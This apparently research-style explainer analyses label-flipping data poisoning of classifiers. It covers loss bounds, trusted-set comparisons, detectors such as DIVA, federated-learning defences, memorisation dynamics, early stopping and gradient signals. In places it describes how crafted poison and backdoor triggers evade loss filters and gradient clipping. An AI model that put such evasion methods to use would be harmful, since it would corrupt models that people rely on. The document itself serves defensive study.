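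$$\text{test loss}(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{\mathcal D_c}\ell(\theta)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{\mathcal D_c\cup\mathcal D_p}\ell(\theta).$$

The inequality always holds because losses are never negative. It is fairly tight when the model fits the malicious examples well, because they then add little to the sum. The approximation before it holds only if the model's loss on the clean training examples is close to its loss on new data.

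Steinhardt and colleagues also have the defender remove outliers before training. They assume that it removes only malicious examples, which is a good approximation only if the filter doesn't throw out clean examples that matter to the model. They look for the highest total loss that any attack could force on a learner that minimises that loss. For convex losses, they can compute an upper limit on this value and an attack that often comes close to it.

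The sum on the right covers $(1+\epsilon)n$ examples but is divided by $n$, so the bound is $1+\epsilon$ times the average training loss. This matches the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ for flips if $\rho$ is replaced by $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, the malicious share of the data.

But the guarantee for flipped labels is less useful than the one for added examples. Adding examples leaves the original random sample of clean data in place, whereas an attacker who flips labels chooses which examples stay correctly labelled, and these may no longer resemble new data. If the attacker flips every label in one recognisable group, for instance, the bound doesn't cover that group.

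For logistic regression with a cap on the weights, the margin identity closes this hole. If the weight vector is no longer than $B$ and no input is longer than $R$, every margin is at least $-BR$, so

$$\text{clean loss}\;\le\;\text{poisoned loss}+\rho BR .$$

This bound also covers the flipped examples. For the toy filter with 10% of its labels flipped and its weight capped at 2.20, the bound is $0.471+0.220=0.691$. The actual clean loss is 0.350, so the bound holds here but is loose.

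When a network overfits, its loss on clean training examples may not predict its loss on new data. The network that copies its nearest neighbour has an average loss of 0.010 on its unflipped training examples and 0.929 on new inputs. No inequality about the training set can rule this out, because the two networks that match the memorising row have identical training losses.

Steinhardt and colleagues deal with overfitting by capping the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clean training loss and the test loss of a linear model then differ by at most

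$$BR\left(\sqrt{\frac4n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

for all permitted weights at once, so an attacker can't get around the limit by steering training to an unlucky choice. This holds for any loss that changes no faster than the margin, which includes the logistic and hinge losses. With a cap of 2.20, inputs of length 1 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.50 for 200 messages, which is useless, and 0.05 for 20,000. Under such a cap, an attack that makes the test loss high also has to leave a high training loss. A network with enough freedom to memorise gets no comparable protection from this formula.

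Their experiments used SVMs and hinge loss, which is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so the average loss is never lower than the error rate. They first gave the defender the true centre of each class, so that it could discard examples too far away. With 30% malicious examples added, the worst-case loss stayed below 0.1 on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. The certified limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, however, adding just 3% malicious examples raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the same defence.

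Results were much worse when the defender had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With 30% malicious examples, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%, because the attacker could move the estimated centres to keep its own examples from being removed. The certificates have to be computed on clean data, so a designer can use them to compare defences in advance but not to show that a dataset already received is safe. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that the upper limits fail for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

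### Comparing training data with a trusted set

A defender who has only the supplied labels can't compute the loss gap, so they usually compare the training loss with the loss on a trusted set. That difference isn't the loss gap, because the examples differ as well as the labels, and several ordinary problems can produce the same difference without an attack.

Holding back a random part of the supplied data from training helps because it gives a third loss to compare. With 20% of all supplied labels flipped, the models above have the following expected losses.

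| Model | Training loss | Loss on held-back supplied data | Loss on trusted set | Error on trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0% |
| Memorising, new inputs unaffected | 0.010 | 0.929 | 0.010 | 0% |
| Memorising, copies nearest neighbour | 0.010 | 1.480 | 0.929 | 20% |
| Steered | 1.332 | 1.332 | 1.609 | 100% |

Overfitting on correct labels raises the loss on the held-back data and the trusted set by about the same amount, because the model trained on neither. If the two losses differ by more than chance would explain, overfitting alone can't account for the gap, and the two sets must differ in their labels or in the kind of data they contain.

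A model that resists the attack does better on the trusted set than on its own training data. This is a good sign for the defender, but it isn't conclusive, because many networks train with distorted images or with parts of the network randomly switched off. Both practices raise the logged training loss even when every label is right.

A change in the data can look like a successful attack. Suppose nobody flips any of the toy filter's labels, but spammers start to avoid the word "prize", so that it indicates the right class for only 70% of new mail instead of 90%. The filter's training loss is still 0.325, but its loss on a trusted set of recent mail is 0.765. The earlier attack, which flipped 10% of the labels, raised the loss on true labels only to 0.350. Relabelling a sample of the training data would tell the two cases apart, because it would find no wrong labels in this one.

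Statistical tests are ambiguous in the same way. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) compares suspect data with a clean reference set and proves that no poisoned item can be exchangeable with clean data. An item is exchangeable if it can be shuffled in among the clean ones without changing their joint probability. A non-malicious change in the data also breaks exchangeability, so if data fail the test, they differ from the reference set, but not necessarily because someone altered them on purpose.

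Natural label errors are even harder to distinguish from an attack. Relabelling finds wrong labels in both cases, and the same errors produce the same losses whether or not they were deliberate. The location of the wrong labels may help, because annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous examples near the boundary between classes, while many of the most damaging flips are far from it. But an attacker who flips labels at random leaves no such pattern.

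### How much a trusted set can resolve

Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 trusted examples right. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{500}}=0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. The true accuracy could easily be 93% or 97%, so a one-point drop would be invisible. Getting the standard error down to half a point takes 1,900 examples.

A defender who still has a model trained before the suspicious data arrived can compare the two models more precisely by testing both on the same examples. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the examples that exactly one model classifies correctly. If these make up only 2% of 500 examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 if each model were tested on a separate set of 500.

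Researchers can use larger test sets. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) uses 5,000 clean images to measure how label flips affect accuracy, and notes that one image changes the figure by 0.02 percentage points. That is the smallest change the test can register, but its sampling error is much larger, with a standard error of about 0.3 points at 95% accuracy.

All of this assumes the trusted labels are right. If 5% of them are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores about 95% accuracy. If the trusted set came through the same compromised pipeline as the training data, the resisting model would have a loss of 0.500 on both sets, and comparing them would not show whether the attack worked.

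*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested how a contaminated trusted set affects a different task, detecting inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. It measured the probability that a triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. When 5% of the trusted set carried the same trigger, this probability fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the detector and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Contaminating up to 2% of the trusted set with an unrelated trigger made almost no difference.

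### Estimating the missing clean accuracy

*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents DIVA, a detector designed to work without a trusted set. DIVA compares a classifier's accuracy on the supplied labels with an estimate of the accuracy it would achieve on clean test data. It flags the dataset if the first exceeds the second by more than a chosen threshold.

This design tests for harm rather than the presence of wrong labels. Chang and colleagues call an attack successful if training accuracy is high and test accuracy is low, as with the network that copies its nearest neighbour. The attack has failed if training accuracy is low and test accuracy is high, as with the resisting model. If both are low, as with the steered model, they call the attack obvious, because nobody would use such a model.

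The estimate comes from a second model, trained on many other datasets. Chang and colleagues made poisoned versions of each dataset at a range of flip rates, using their own fast attack, FALFA, and noisy versions with random flips. They trained classifiers on these versions and measured their accuracy on clean test data. They also computed complexity measures for each version, such as how much the classes overlap and how well simple classifiers can separate them. They then trained the second model, a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), to predict the clean test accuracy from these measures.

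DIVA was tested on ten standard two-class datasets, each time with its regression trained on the other nine. The typical error in the predicted clean accuracy was 10 percentage points for random flips and 11 to 12 for three attacks, two of which were absent from the regression's training data. At a 10% flip rate, FALFA lowered test accuracy by 2.3 to 11.6 points depending on the dataset, so the estimate was usually off by more than the damage it was supposed to detect. For a classifier with 85% accuracy, testing on nine trusted examples would give an estimate about as good as DIVA's.

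DIVA was therefore only moderately good at telling poisoned datasets from clean ones. On the real datasets, a poisoned set got a higher score than a clean one 76% of the time for FALFA and 78% for the attack by Xiao and colleagues. For an older attack that adds examples to the data, the figure was only 60%. Chang and colleagues point out that this attack did little damage on half the datasets. If a detector is meant to find harm, it might be correct for it not to flag those datasets.

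They also tested whether DIVA confuses noise with poisoning, using synthetic datasets and a threshold that let 98% of clean, noise-free datasets pass. They compared DIVA with a detector built from Paudice and colleagues' relabelling method, which flags a dataset if relabelling changes too many labels.

| Random label noise | Unpoisoned datasets that DIVA passes | Unpoisoned datasets that the relabelling detector passes |
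|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% | 94% |
| 20% | 72% | 88% |
| 30% | 54% | 68% |
| 40% | 50% | 46% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that DIVA can distinguish noisy data from poisoned data and that the relabelling detector can't, but their figures for unpoisoned data mostly don't support this. DIVA raised more false alarms than the relabelling detector at every noise level from 5% to 35%. It was better at detecting heavy attacks, catching 66% of datasets at a 40% flip rate without added noise, compared with 32% for the relabelling detector. At a 5% flip rate it caught 12%, so it would miss most small attacks.

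### Accuracy gaps between participants

In federated learning, the server can compare participants with one another, which partly makes up for the missing clean baseline. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each participant measures and reports the shared model's accuracy on its own local labels. If honest data dominate training, the model's predictions don't match the flipped labels, so the participants who flipped them report low accuracy. The server gives less weight to participants who keep scoring below the average and eventually excludes them.

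In the tests, 40% of participants swapped the labels of paired classes, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, throughout their data. The server identified all 40 attackers among 100 participants on MNIST and all 8 among 20 on CIFAR-10, with no false alarms, within 9 to 18 rounds. On evenly divided MNIST data, accuracy averaged over all rounds was 97%, compared with 52% when the server used plain averaging.

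The low accuracy that identifies attackers is a sign that the shared model is resisting the attack, as is a positive gap. If an attack had already made the shared model predict the wrong classes, the attackers would report high accuracy and the server would start excluding honest participants. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the shared model is too corrupted, and that an honest participant with noisy labels, poor data or an unusual mix of classes may look like an attacker. They also assume that attackers can't falsify the accuracy they report.

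Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, measured accuracy in the opposite direction, testing each participant's model on correctly labelled data held by the server. They simulated three participants, each of whom trained a network intrusion detector on data from CICIDS2017, a public traffic dataset, with a different mix of attack types. Each detector was a random forest of 100 trees, and the server pooled the votes of all 300 trees. One participant flipped a random share of its labels.

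| Labels flipped by the attacker | Accuracy of the attacker's own model | Accuracy of the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The attacker ruined its own model but had essentially no effect on the shared one, because the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. The drop in the attacker's accuracy is good evidence that its model learned from bad labels, but not that the attack on the federation succeeded.

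Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could spot the attacker at flip rates of 40% or more, which fits the precision of a modest trusted set. On a trusted set of 500 examples, the attacker's model would make about 12 mistakes at a 40% flip rate, while a clean model would usually make none. At a 20% flip rate, the attacker's model would make about one mistake, which is too few to justify an accusation.

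However, they did not build or test such a detector, and their results come from a single simulation with one attacker. They also expect the shared model to suffer if the server averages parameters instead of pooling votes. The result at 60% is puzzling because, by the one-half rule, a flexible classifier should be wrong most of the time, yet this one was right on 84% of the test data. The flips may have been less uniform than the description implies, so the exact size of that drop may not be reliable.

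## How do the two losses change as a network trains?

When labels are flipped at random, a large network usually learns the general rule first and then memorises the individual wrong labels, so the same network can resist the flips early in training and fit them later. In the earlier separable example with 20% of the labels flipped, the network would give every true class 80% probability at the end of the first phase and every supplied label 99% probability at the end of the second.

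| Point in training | Loss on correct labels | Loss on flipped labels | Poisoned loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Rule learned | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| Flips memorised | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.929 |

The poisoned loss falls throughout training, while the clean loss falls at first and then climbs above its starting value. The loss gap therefore changes from positive to negative. In the first phase, the loss on the flipped labels more than doubles because the network becomes confident in the classes those labels contradict. This rise isn't visible in the training log because the total loss on the other 80% of the labels falls by more.

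The held-out clean loss also falls in the first phase. It often rises afterwards, though this depends on how much the memorised labels affect predictions for new inputs.

### How long the first phase lasts

Baygorrea and Gomes followed both phases in a small network with two hidden layers. They trained it on MNIST for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 images, after changing a share of the labels to random wrong digits. The table gives averages over ten runs.

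| Flip rate | Flipped examples given their true class at epoch 5 | Flipped labels memorised by epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before the network had memorised many of the flipped labels. It had memorised a tenth of them by about epoch 10 to 12 and half by epoch 18 to 23.

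At an 80% flip rate, the network matched only 20% of the supplied labels at epoch 5, yet it gave the true class for most of the flipped examples. By epoch 200 it matched 96% of the supplied labels but classified only 20% of the test images correctly. At every flip rate, the final test accuracy was within six points of the share of training labels that were correct, which is roughly the accuracy that copying the label of the nearest training example would give. The network therefore didn't store the wrong labels as isolated exceptions.

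Baygorrea and Gomes found much the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, but they tested only one architecture and only artificial flips.

### Why the correct labels win at first

At the start of training, all labels produce equally large gradients, so the correct labels, which are the majority, determine the direction of the weight updates. The gradients from flipped labels grow as the model learns. At a 20% flip rate, a model that can't memorise stops at 80% confidence in the correct labels, where the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel. To memorise a flipped label, the model needs a direction in weight space along which the gradients from other labels don't oppose that label's gradient.

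Suppose a spam filter trains on 100 messages in which "prize" always indicates the true class, but an attacker has flipped 20 of the labels. Each message also contains one word that appears in no other message. The filter has a weight for "prize" and for each of these unique words. All weights start at zero, and each step has size 1. The first gradient is 0.3 for "prize", because 80 labels raise its weight and 20 lower it, but only 0.005 for each unique word, because it appears in one message. After ten steps the filter gives the true class a probability of about 77%, almost entirely because of "prize".

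Once the pulls on "prize" cancel, each flipped label still pulls on its unique word with a strength of 0.008 per step, and no other message opposes it. After about 240 steps, the filter starts to predict the flipped labels, and the poisoned loss has fallen from about 0.50 to 0.25. Memorisation does no harm in this example, because a new message doesn't contain those unique words and the filter classifies it by "prize" alone. With real images, the features that let a network fit one wrong label also occur in other images.

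*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proves that both phases occur in linear classification with many features. The data form two clouds of points, centred on $v$ and $-v$. There are fewer features than examples, but more features than the expected number of correct labels. If the clouds are tight enough, gradient descent at first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and the classifier gets more of the wrongly labelled examples right. Meanwhile the prediction errors $p-y$, which set how much each label contributes to the gradient, shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

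The proof follows the same steps as the example with the unique words. Early on, all the errors are about the same size, so the gradient points along the average of the examples, which is determined by the correctly labeled majority. Once the classifier is aligned with $v$, the gradient starts to point at right angles to $v$, and with enough features there are enough such directions to fit all the wrong labels. The two phases therefore don't require a deep network. Liu and colleagues also observed them in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

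### A task where the wrong labels came first

Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They replaced a share of the answers with random wrong ones and computed every gradient on the full training set. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This happened with every optimiser they tried, and the difference was larger at lower flip rates.

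Their explanation starts from the summed gradients of the correct labels, $g_c$, and of the flipped labels, $g_f$. A small step against $g_c+g_f$ lowers the average loss on the $n_f$ flipped examples at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{g_f\cdot(g_c+g_f)}{n_f},$$

and the same formula with $g_c$ and $n_c$ in place of $g_f$ and $n_f$ gives the rate for the correct ones. Liu and Lu found that $g_c$ and $g_f$ partly opposed each other at the start of training, but that both rates were positive. They argue that when the flipped set is small, each flipped example can get a larger push.

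Size alone can't explain this, because a smaller set also has a smaller total gradient. In the example with 100 messages, counting only the weight for "prize", the first gradients are $g_c=-40$ and $g_f=10$. The rates are $+15$ for correct labels and $-15$ for flipped ones, so the first step raises the loss on the flipped labels even though there are only 20 of them.

The task probably matters more. Many images of a digit look alike, so each correct label helps the network fit the others from the first training step. In Liu and Lu's task, the inputs are separate symbols, and a network that hasn't yet discovered addition has to fit the correct answers one by one too. Their networks quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy improved substantially only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

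Batch size may also contribute. Full-batch training includes the same flipped labels in every step, but with small batches, as Liu and Lu point out, the direction that helps to memorise the flips in one batch generally doesn't help with the next. Epoch counts aren't comparable, because one epoch of full-batch training is a single step, whereas Baygorrea and Gomes's network had taken more than a thousand steps by epoch 5.

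Liu and Lu also report that their network learned the wrong labels before the correct ones on MNIST, but chance explains those figures. With 20% of the labels flipped, the network matched 10.75% of the flipped labels after one full-batch epoch and only 2.89% of the correct ones, which is worse than random guessing. A network that gives the true class for 2.89% of images and hasn't memorised anything should match a random wrong label $(100-2.89)/9=10.79\%$ of the time. After the second epoch, the network matched 48.09% of the correct labels and 5.71% of the flipped ones, where chance predicts 5.77%. Chance doesn't explain the arithmetic results, because a random match is rare with 113 possible answers and the networks went on to fit the wrong answers.

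### Finding flipped labels by their loss

If flipped examples have a high loss in the first phase, a defender can use that loss to find them. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. The defender ranks the examples by their loss against the supplied labels and, if the flip rate is 20%, trusts only the 80% with the lowest loss.

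The loss distinguishes randomly flipped examples from correctly labelled ones very well, provided the defender checks it early in training. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged each example's loss over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs and measured how often a flipped example had a higher average than a correctly labelled one (0.5 would be chance).

| Flip rate | First 10 epochs | First 25 epochs | First 50 epochs |
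|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

The longer averages still include the early epochs, so the loss at epoch 50 alone would presumably separate the examples less well.

The method is weaker when the flips follow a pattern. Song and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 40% of the labels flipped. The losses of correct and flipped labels were well separated when the wrong classes were chosen at random, but overlapped heavily when all the flipped labels from a given class were changed to the same wrong class. They also overlapped on FOOD-101N, a collection of food photographs with natural label errors.

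Part of this overlap would occur without memorisation. A network that has learned the general rule and the pattern of the flips gives the true class a probability of 60%, so a correct label has a loss of $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. If the flips are random, the other 99 classes share the remaining 40%, and a flipped label has a loss of 5.51. If all the flips go to one class, that class gets the 40%, and a flipped label has a loss of 0.92. Song and colleagues also found that the network memorised these paired flips sooner.

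Correctly labelled examples can have a high loss too. In the toy filter with 20 flips among 200 messages, 36 messages have a supplied label that doesn't match the one "prize" predicts, and these have the high loss. Of these, 18 are flips and 18 are correctly labelled exceptions to the rule. The other two flips have a low loss. A flipped message has a higher loss than a correctly labelled one 90% of the time, counting ties as half, but if a defender discarded every high-loss message, half of the discarded messages would be correctly labelled. Training for longer wouldn't help, because the filter can't distinguish these flips from the exceptions at any point.

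Discarding them also has a cost. Liu and colleagues point out that the examples left over tend to be easy ones, which produce small gradients and slow learning down, and they may be too limited for the network to generalise well. Their own method keeps all the examples and adds a term to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\ln\bigl(1-p_i\cdot t_i\bigr).$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's current class probabilities for example $i$, $t_i$ is a target computed from its past predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term is lowest when $p_i$ and $t_i$ agree. As long as the early predictions were right, it keeps correctly labeled examples contributing to the gradient after the network has fitted them, and cancels much of the contribution from examples with flipped labels.

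*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate hard examples from wrong labels by using the history of the network's predictions instead of a single loss. For each of two altered versions of an input, it keeps four running averages of the predictions, from older to more recent, and computes the loss of each average. If the loss falls steadily for both versions, the method treats the label as correct when the network always predicts the same class for both, and the example as a boundary case when it doesn't. If the loss doesn't fall steadily for both, the method treats the label as wrong and trains on the input without it. The method doesn't need the flip rate, but it assumes that the loss on a wrong label won't fall steadily.

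### What early stopping buys

A defender can also leave the flipped labels in place and stop training before the network memorises them. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several rules for when to stop. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | No flips | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
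| Stop when the training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Stopping once the training loss had fallen by less than 1% over five epochs was almost as bad as not stopping at all. The poisoned loss keeps falling while the network memorises, so it levels off only after most of the damage is done.

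Noisy held-out labels work because, for random flips, accuracy against them rises and falls with true accuracy. If $A$ is the true accuracy on ten classes, the accuracy against the flipped labels is

$$(1-\rho)A+\frac{\rho(1-A)}{9}.$$

A one-point change in true accuracy changes the measured accuracy by 0.78 points at a 20% flip rate but by only 0.11 points at 80%, so the defender needs more held-out images at the higher rate. At 80%, the rule lost 3.8 points with 500 held-out images and 0.8 points with 5,000.

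Label Wave needs no held-out data. It counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count reaches its first minimum, before memorisation makes the predictions unstable again. The table shows one of the best settings. Other settings lost up to 5.6 points at an 80% flip rate.

Song and colleagues suggest ending training on the full dataset when the error on a clean validation set is lowest or, if the defender knows the flip rate, when the training error falls to that rate. The second rule would be exact if the network fitted every correct label before any wrong one, but the network doesn't quite do that, and this rule performed worse than the first. They then continue training only on the examples whose supplied labels the network already predicts, updating this set as training proceeds. On two datasets with natural label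 errors, this approach, sometimes combined with label correction, had a test error 0.4 to 8.2 points lower than other methods.

### Harmful flips with a low loss

All these methods assume that the network learns the right rule first. An attacker who chooses the flips may be able to prevent that.

In the one-weight filter with ten messages, flipping the label of the message whose feature value is 10 makes the filter misclassify every message. After training, the loss is 0.605 on the flipped message and 0.702 on each of the other nine, so a defender who removed the message with the highest loss would remove a correctly labeled one and keep the flipped one. Checking the losses earlier in training wouldn't help, because all ten start at 0.693 and, with small steps, the loss on the flipped message falls from the first step while the loss on the others rises. A defender who trusted labels with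 steadily falling loss would therefore accept the flipped label and suspect the correct ones.

Concentrated flips can cause the same problem in a larger dataset. In the earlier example, where the attacker flips two thirds of the labels in a group that makes up 3% of the messages, a flexible model learns the wrong class for the whole group. The flipped labels then have a loss of 0.405 and the group's correct labels a loss of 1.099. If the network fits all the other messages almost perfectly, removing the 1% of messages with the highest loss would remove exactly the group's correctly labeled messages. Losses measured earlier in training could still reveal the flips if the network at first classified the group by a rule it had learned from the other messages. Held-out labels with the same flips would make the problem worse, because the wrong prediction for the group would score better on them.

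Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five kinds of filter. One of these filters trains a model on all the data, discards the 5% of each class with the highest loss, and retrains. To get past it, one of their attacks first searches for weights that give a high test error but a low training error, then for poisoned examples that would lead training to those weights and have a low loss under them. The attacks also place many poisoned examples close together, so a model that fits one fits them all.

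Koh and colleagues added 3% poisoned examples and raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. On the Enron data, the loss filter reduced the error caused by one of the attacks by a few percentage points, because the attack had to round its word counts to whole numbers, which sometimes raised the loss on a poisoned message. The same attack had almost no effect on telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

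These attackers knew the test set and the training procedure. They also added new examples and chose their inputs, so the error rates don't apply to an attacker who can only flip labels. Such an attacker can use only inputs already in the dataset, and may not find any as useful as the message with a feature value of 10.

### When to read the loss

For random flips, the losses are most useful after the network has learned the general rule and before it starts to memorise. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, this was roughly from epoch 3 to epoch 10. These epochs won't carry over to other networks, but a defender who roughly knows the flip rate can watch the training accuracy instead. At epoch 5 of those runs, it was 79% with a 20% flip rate and 59% with a 40% flip rate, close to the share of correct labels in each case.

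Measurements taken only after training miss most of this. At the end of those runs, the networks matched 99.2% and 98.7% of the supplied labels, but their test accuracies were 85.5% and 65.9%. The individual losses are also less useful by then, because the network has fitted nearly all the flipped labels along with the correct ones.

Losses measured late in training can also hide useful learning. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks kept improving on new sums long after they had fitted every training answer. Even when 80% of those answers were wrong, keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights gave a trained network near-perfect test accuracy. The network had learned to add, but the memorised answers were interfering with its output.

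A defender who has only the finished model and its training data can recover the early losses by training a new network for a few epochs and recording the loss on every example. This takes far less compute than a full training run and should expose most random flips. It won't expose a flip like the one in the ten-message filter, because the loss on that example is never high, and label-only backdoors need separate audits.

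## What does the size of the gradient reveal?

Training software often logs the size of the gradient along with the loss. Once a model has learned the general rule, an example with a flipped label produces a larger gradient than a correctly labeled one, so the examples with the largest gradients are sometimes the poisoned ones. But there is little evidence that the attacks that produce the largest gradients do the most damage.

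### Long gradients and a cap on them

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, argue that the gradients of poisoned examples are larger than those of clean ones and point in a different direction. They tested this by adding 100 poisoned images to 10,800 Fashion-MNIST images, half dresses and half coats. Each poisoned image blended a dress with a coat and was labelled "dress". At the strongest setting, the blend should be entirely coat, making it a copy of a real image with a flipped label.

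They trained a linear classifier on these images for 40 epochs and, in each epoch, compared the average gradient of the clean examples with that of the poisoned ones. The poisoned average was longer and pointed against the clean one. The difference in length was even larger when they added the poisoned images while continuing to train a small network that had already learned from clean data, because its gradients on the clean examples were already small.

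If harmful examples have long gradients, shortening those gradients should limit the harm. Hong and colleagues used gradient clipping, which scales an example's gradient down to a chosen length if it is longer.

Clipping each message's gradient would defeat the attack on the one-weight filter trained on ten messages. At a weight of zero, a cap of 0.5 reduces the flipped message's gradient from +5 to +0.5, so the summed gradient is −4 instead of +0.5. The weight then rises to about 2.83, and the filter classifies all ten messages correctly.

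Hong and colleagues found a similar benefit against a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. On a linear model of customers' purchases, the attack succeeded 47% of the time without clipping and 9% with a tight cap. But a cap applies to each gradient separately, so the gradients of several poisoned examples can still add up. When the attacker could add several, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every cap the researchers tried. Tightening the cap only raised the average number of examples needed from about one to about five.

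### Equal ratios, unequal damage

Hong and colleagues also compared two attacks on overall accuracy, again using the dresses and coats. One flipped labels at random, and the other, by Steinhardt and colleagues, chose both the inputs and the labels. The table gives the results with 40% poison, meaning 4,320 poisoned examples added to the 10,800 clean ones, or 28.6% of the combined set. It shows the fall in accuracy as a share of the clean model's accuracy.

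| Attack | Length ratio, poisoned to clean | Fall in accuracy | Length ratio with clipping | Fall in accuracy with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.527 | 2.8% | 2.221 | 1.1% |
| Crafted examples | 2.497 | 17.8% | 3.645 | No improvement |

The crafted attack did more than six times as much damage as random flips, although its gradient ratio was slightly lower. Clipping at a cap of 4 more than halved the damage from random flips but did nothing against the crafted examples. Lowering the cap to 2 increased the damage from the crafted examples to 21.7%.

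The two ratios are probably so close because training forces them to be. When training converges, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If $n_c$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, and $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ are their average gradients, then

$$n_c\,\bar g_c+n_p\,\bar g_p=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\lVert\bar g_p\rVert}{\lVert\bar g_c\rVert}=\frac{n_c}{n_p}=\frac{10{,}800}{4{,}320}=2.5 .$$

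Any attack that adds this many examples would end up with a ratio of about 2.5, whether it ruins the classifier or does nothing, and the two averages would point in exactly opposite directions. A clean dataset split arbitrarily into groups of these sizes would give the same result, unless both averages were zero. This assumes that the ratio compares the lengths of the two averages, as Hong and colleagues' description suggests, and not the average lengths of individual gradients. With clipping, training balances the clipped gradients instead of the original ones, which may be why clipping lowered one ratio and raised the other.

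The crafted attack could do so much damage because its poison was repetitive. It consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 dress examples of two kinds. Identical examples push the weights in the same direction, and Hong and colleagues found that the classifier fitted them first and then adjusted its boundary to the clean data. An attacker who can only flip labels can't add thousands of copies of one image, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage a better choice of flips would do.

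### Where the length misleads

The gradient over the whole training set is even less informative, because it is zero at any minimum that training reaches, whether the labels are clean or flipped.

A training log usually records the gradient of one batch, which doesn't settle at zero because every batch is a different sample. When the toy filter is trained with batches of 32, the gradient's typical length at the end of training is 0.053 on clean labels and 0.068 after an attacker flips 10% of them. But the length would also be 0.068 with correct labels if "prize" indicated the right class for only 82% of the messages.

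Early in training, flipping labels can shrink the gradient, and the most harmful attack may shrink it the most. The 10% attack causes no errors in the toy filter and shrinks its first gradient only from 0.40 to 0.32. The attack that flips 81 well-chosen labels ruins the filter and shrinks that gradient to 0.005.

In networks that can memorise, the large gradients from poisoned examples shrink as the attack succeeds. Hong and colleagues showed this with a backdoor. They copied some training images, put a white square in the corner of each copy, labelled the copies "coat" and continued training a network with them. The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones in the early epochs, but the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size fell towards zero as the network learned the trigger. An example produces a large gradient only while the model gives its label a low probability, and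 the backdoor works once that probability is high.

Correct labels can have long gradients too, as the toy filter's correctly labelled exceptions to the "prize" rule do.

The gradient's length also depends on the units of the inputs. If the filter coded the presence of "prize" as $\pm10$ instead of $\pm1$, it could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, but every gradient would be ten times as long. A length threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

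### An attack that cancels the gradient

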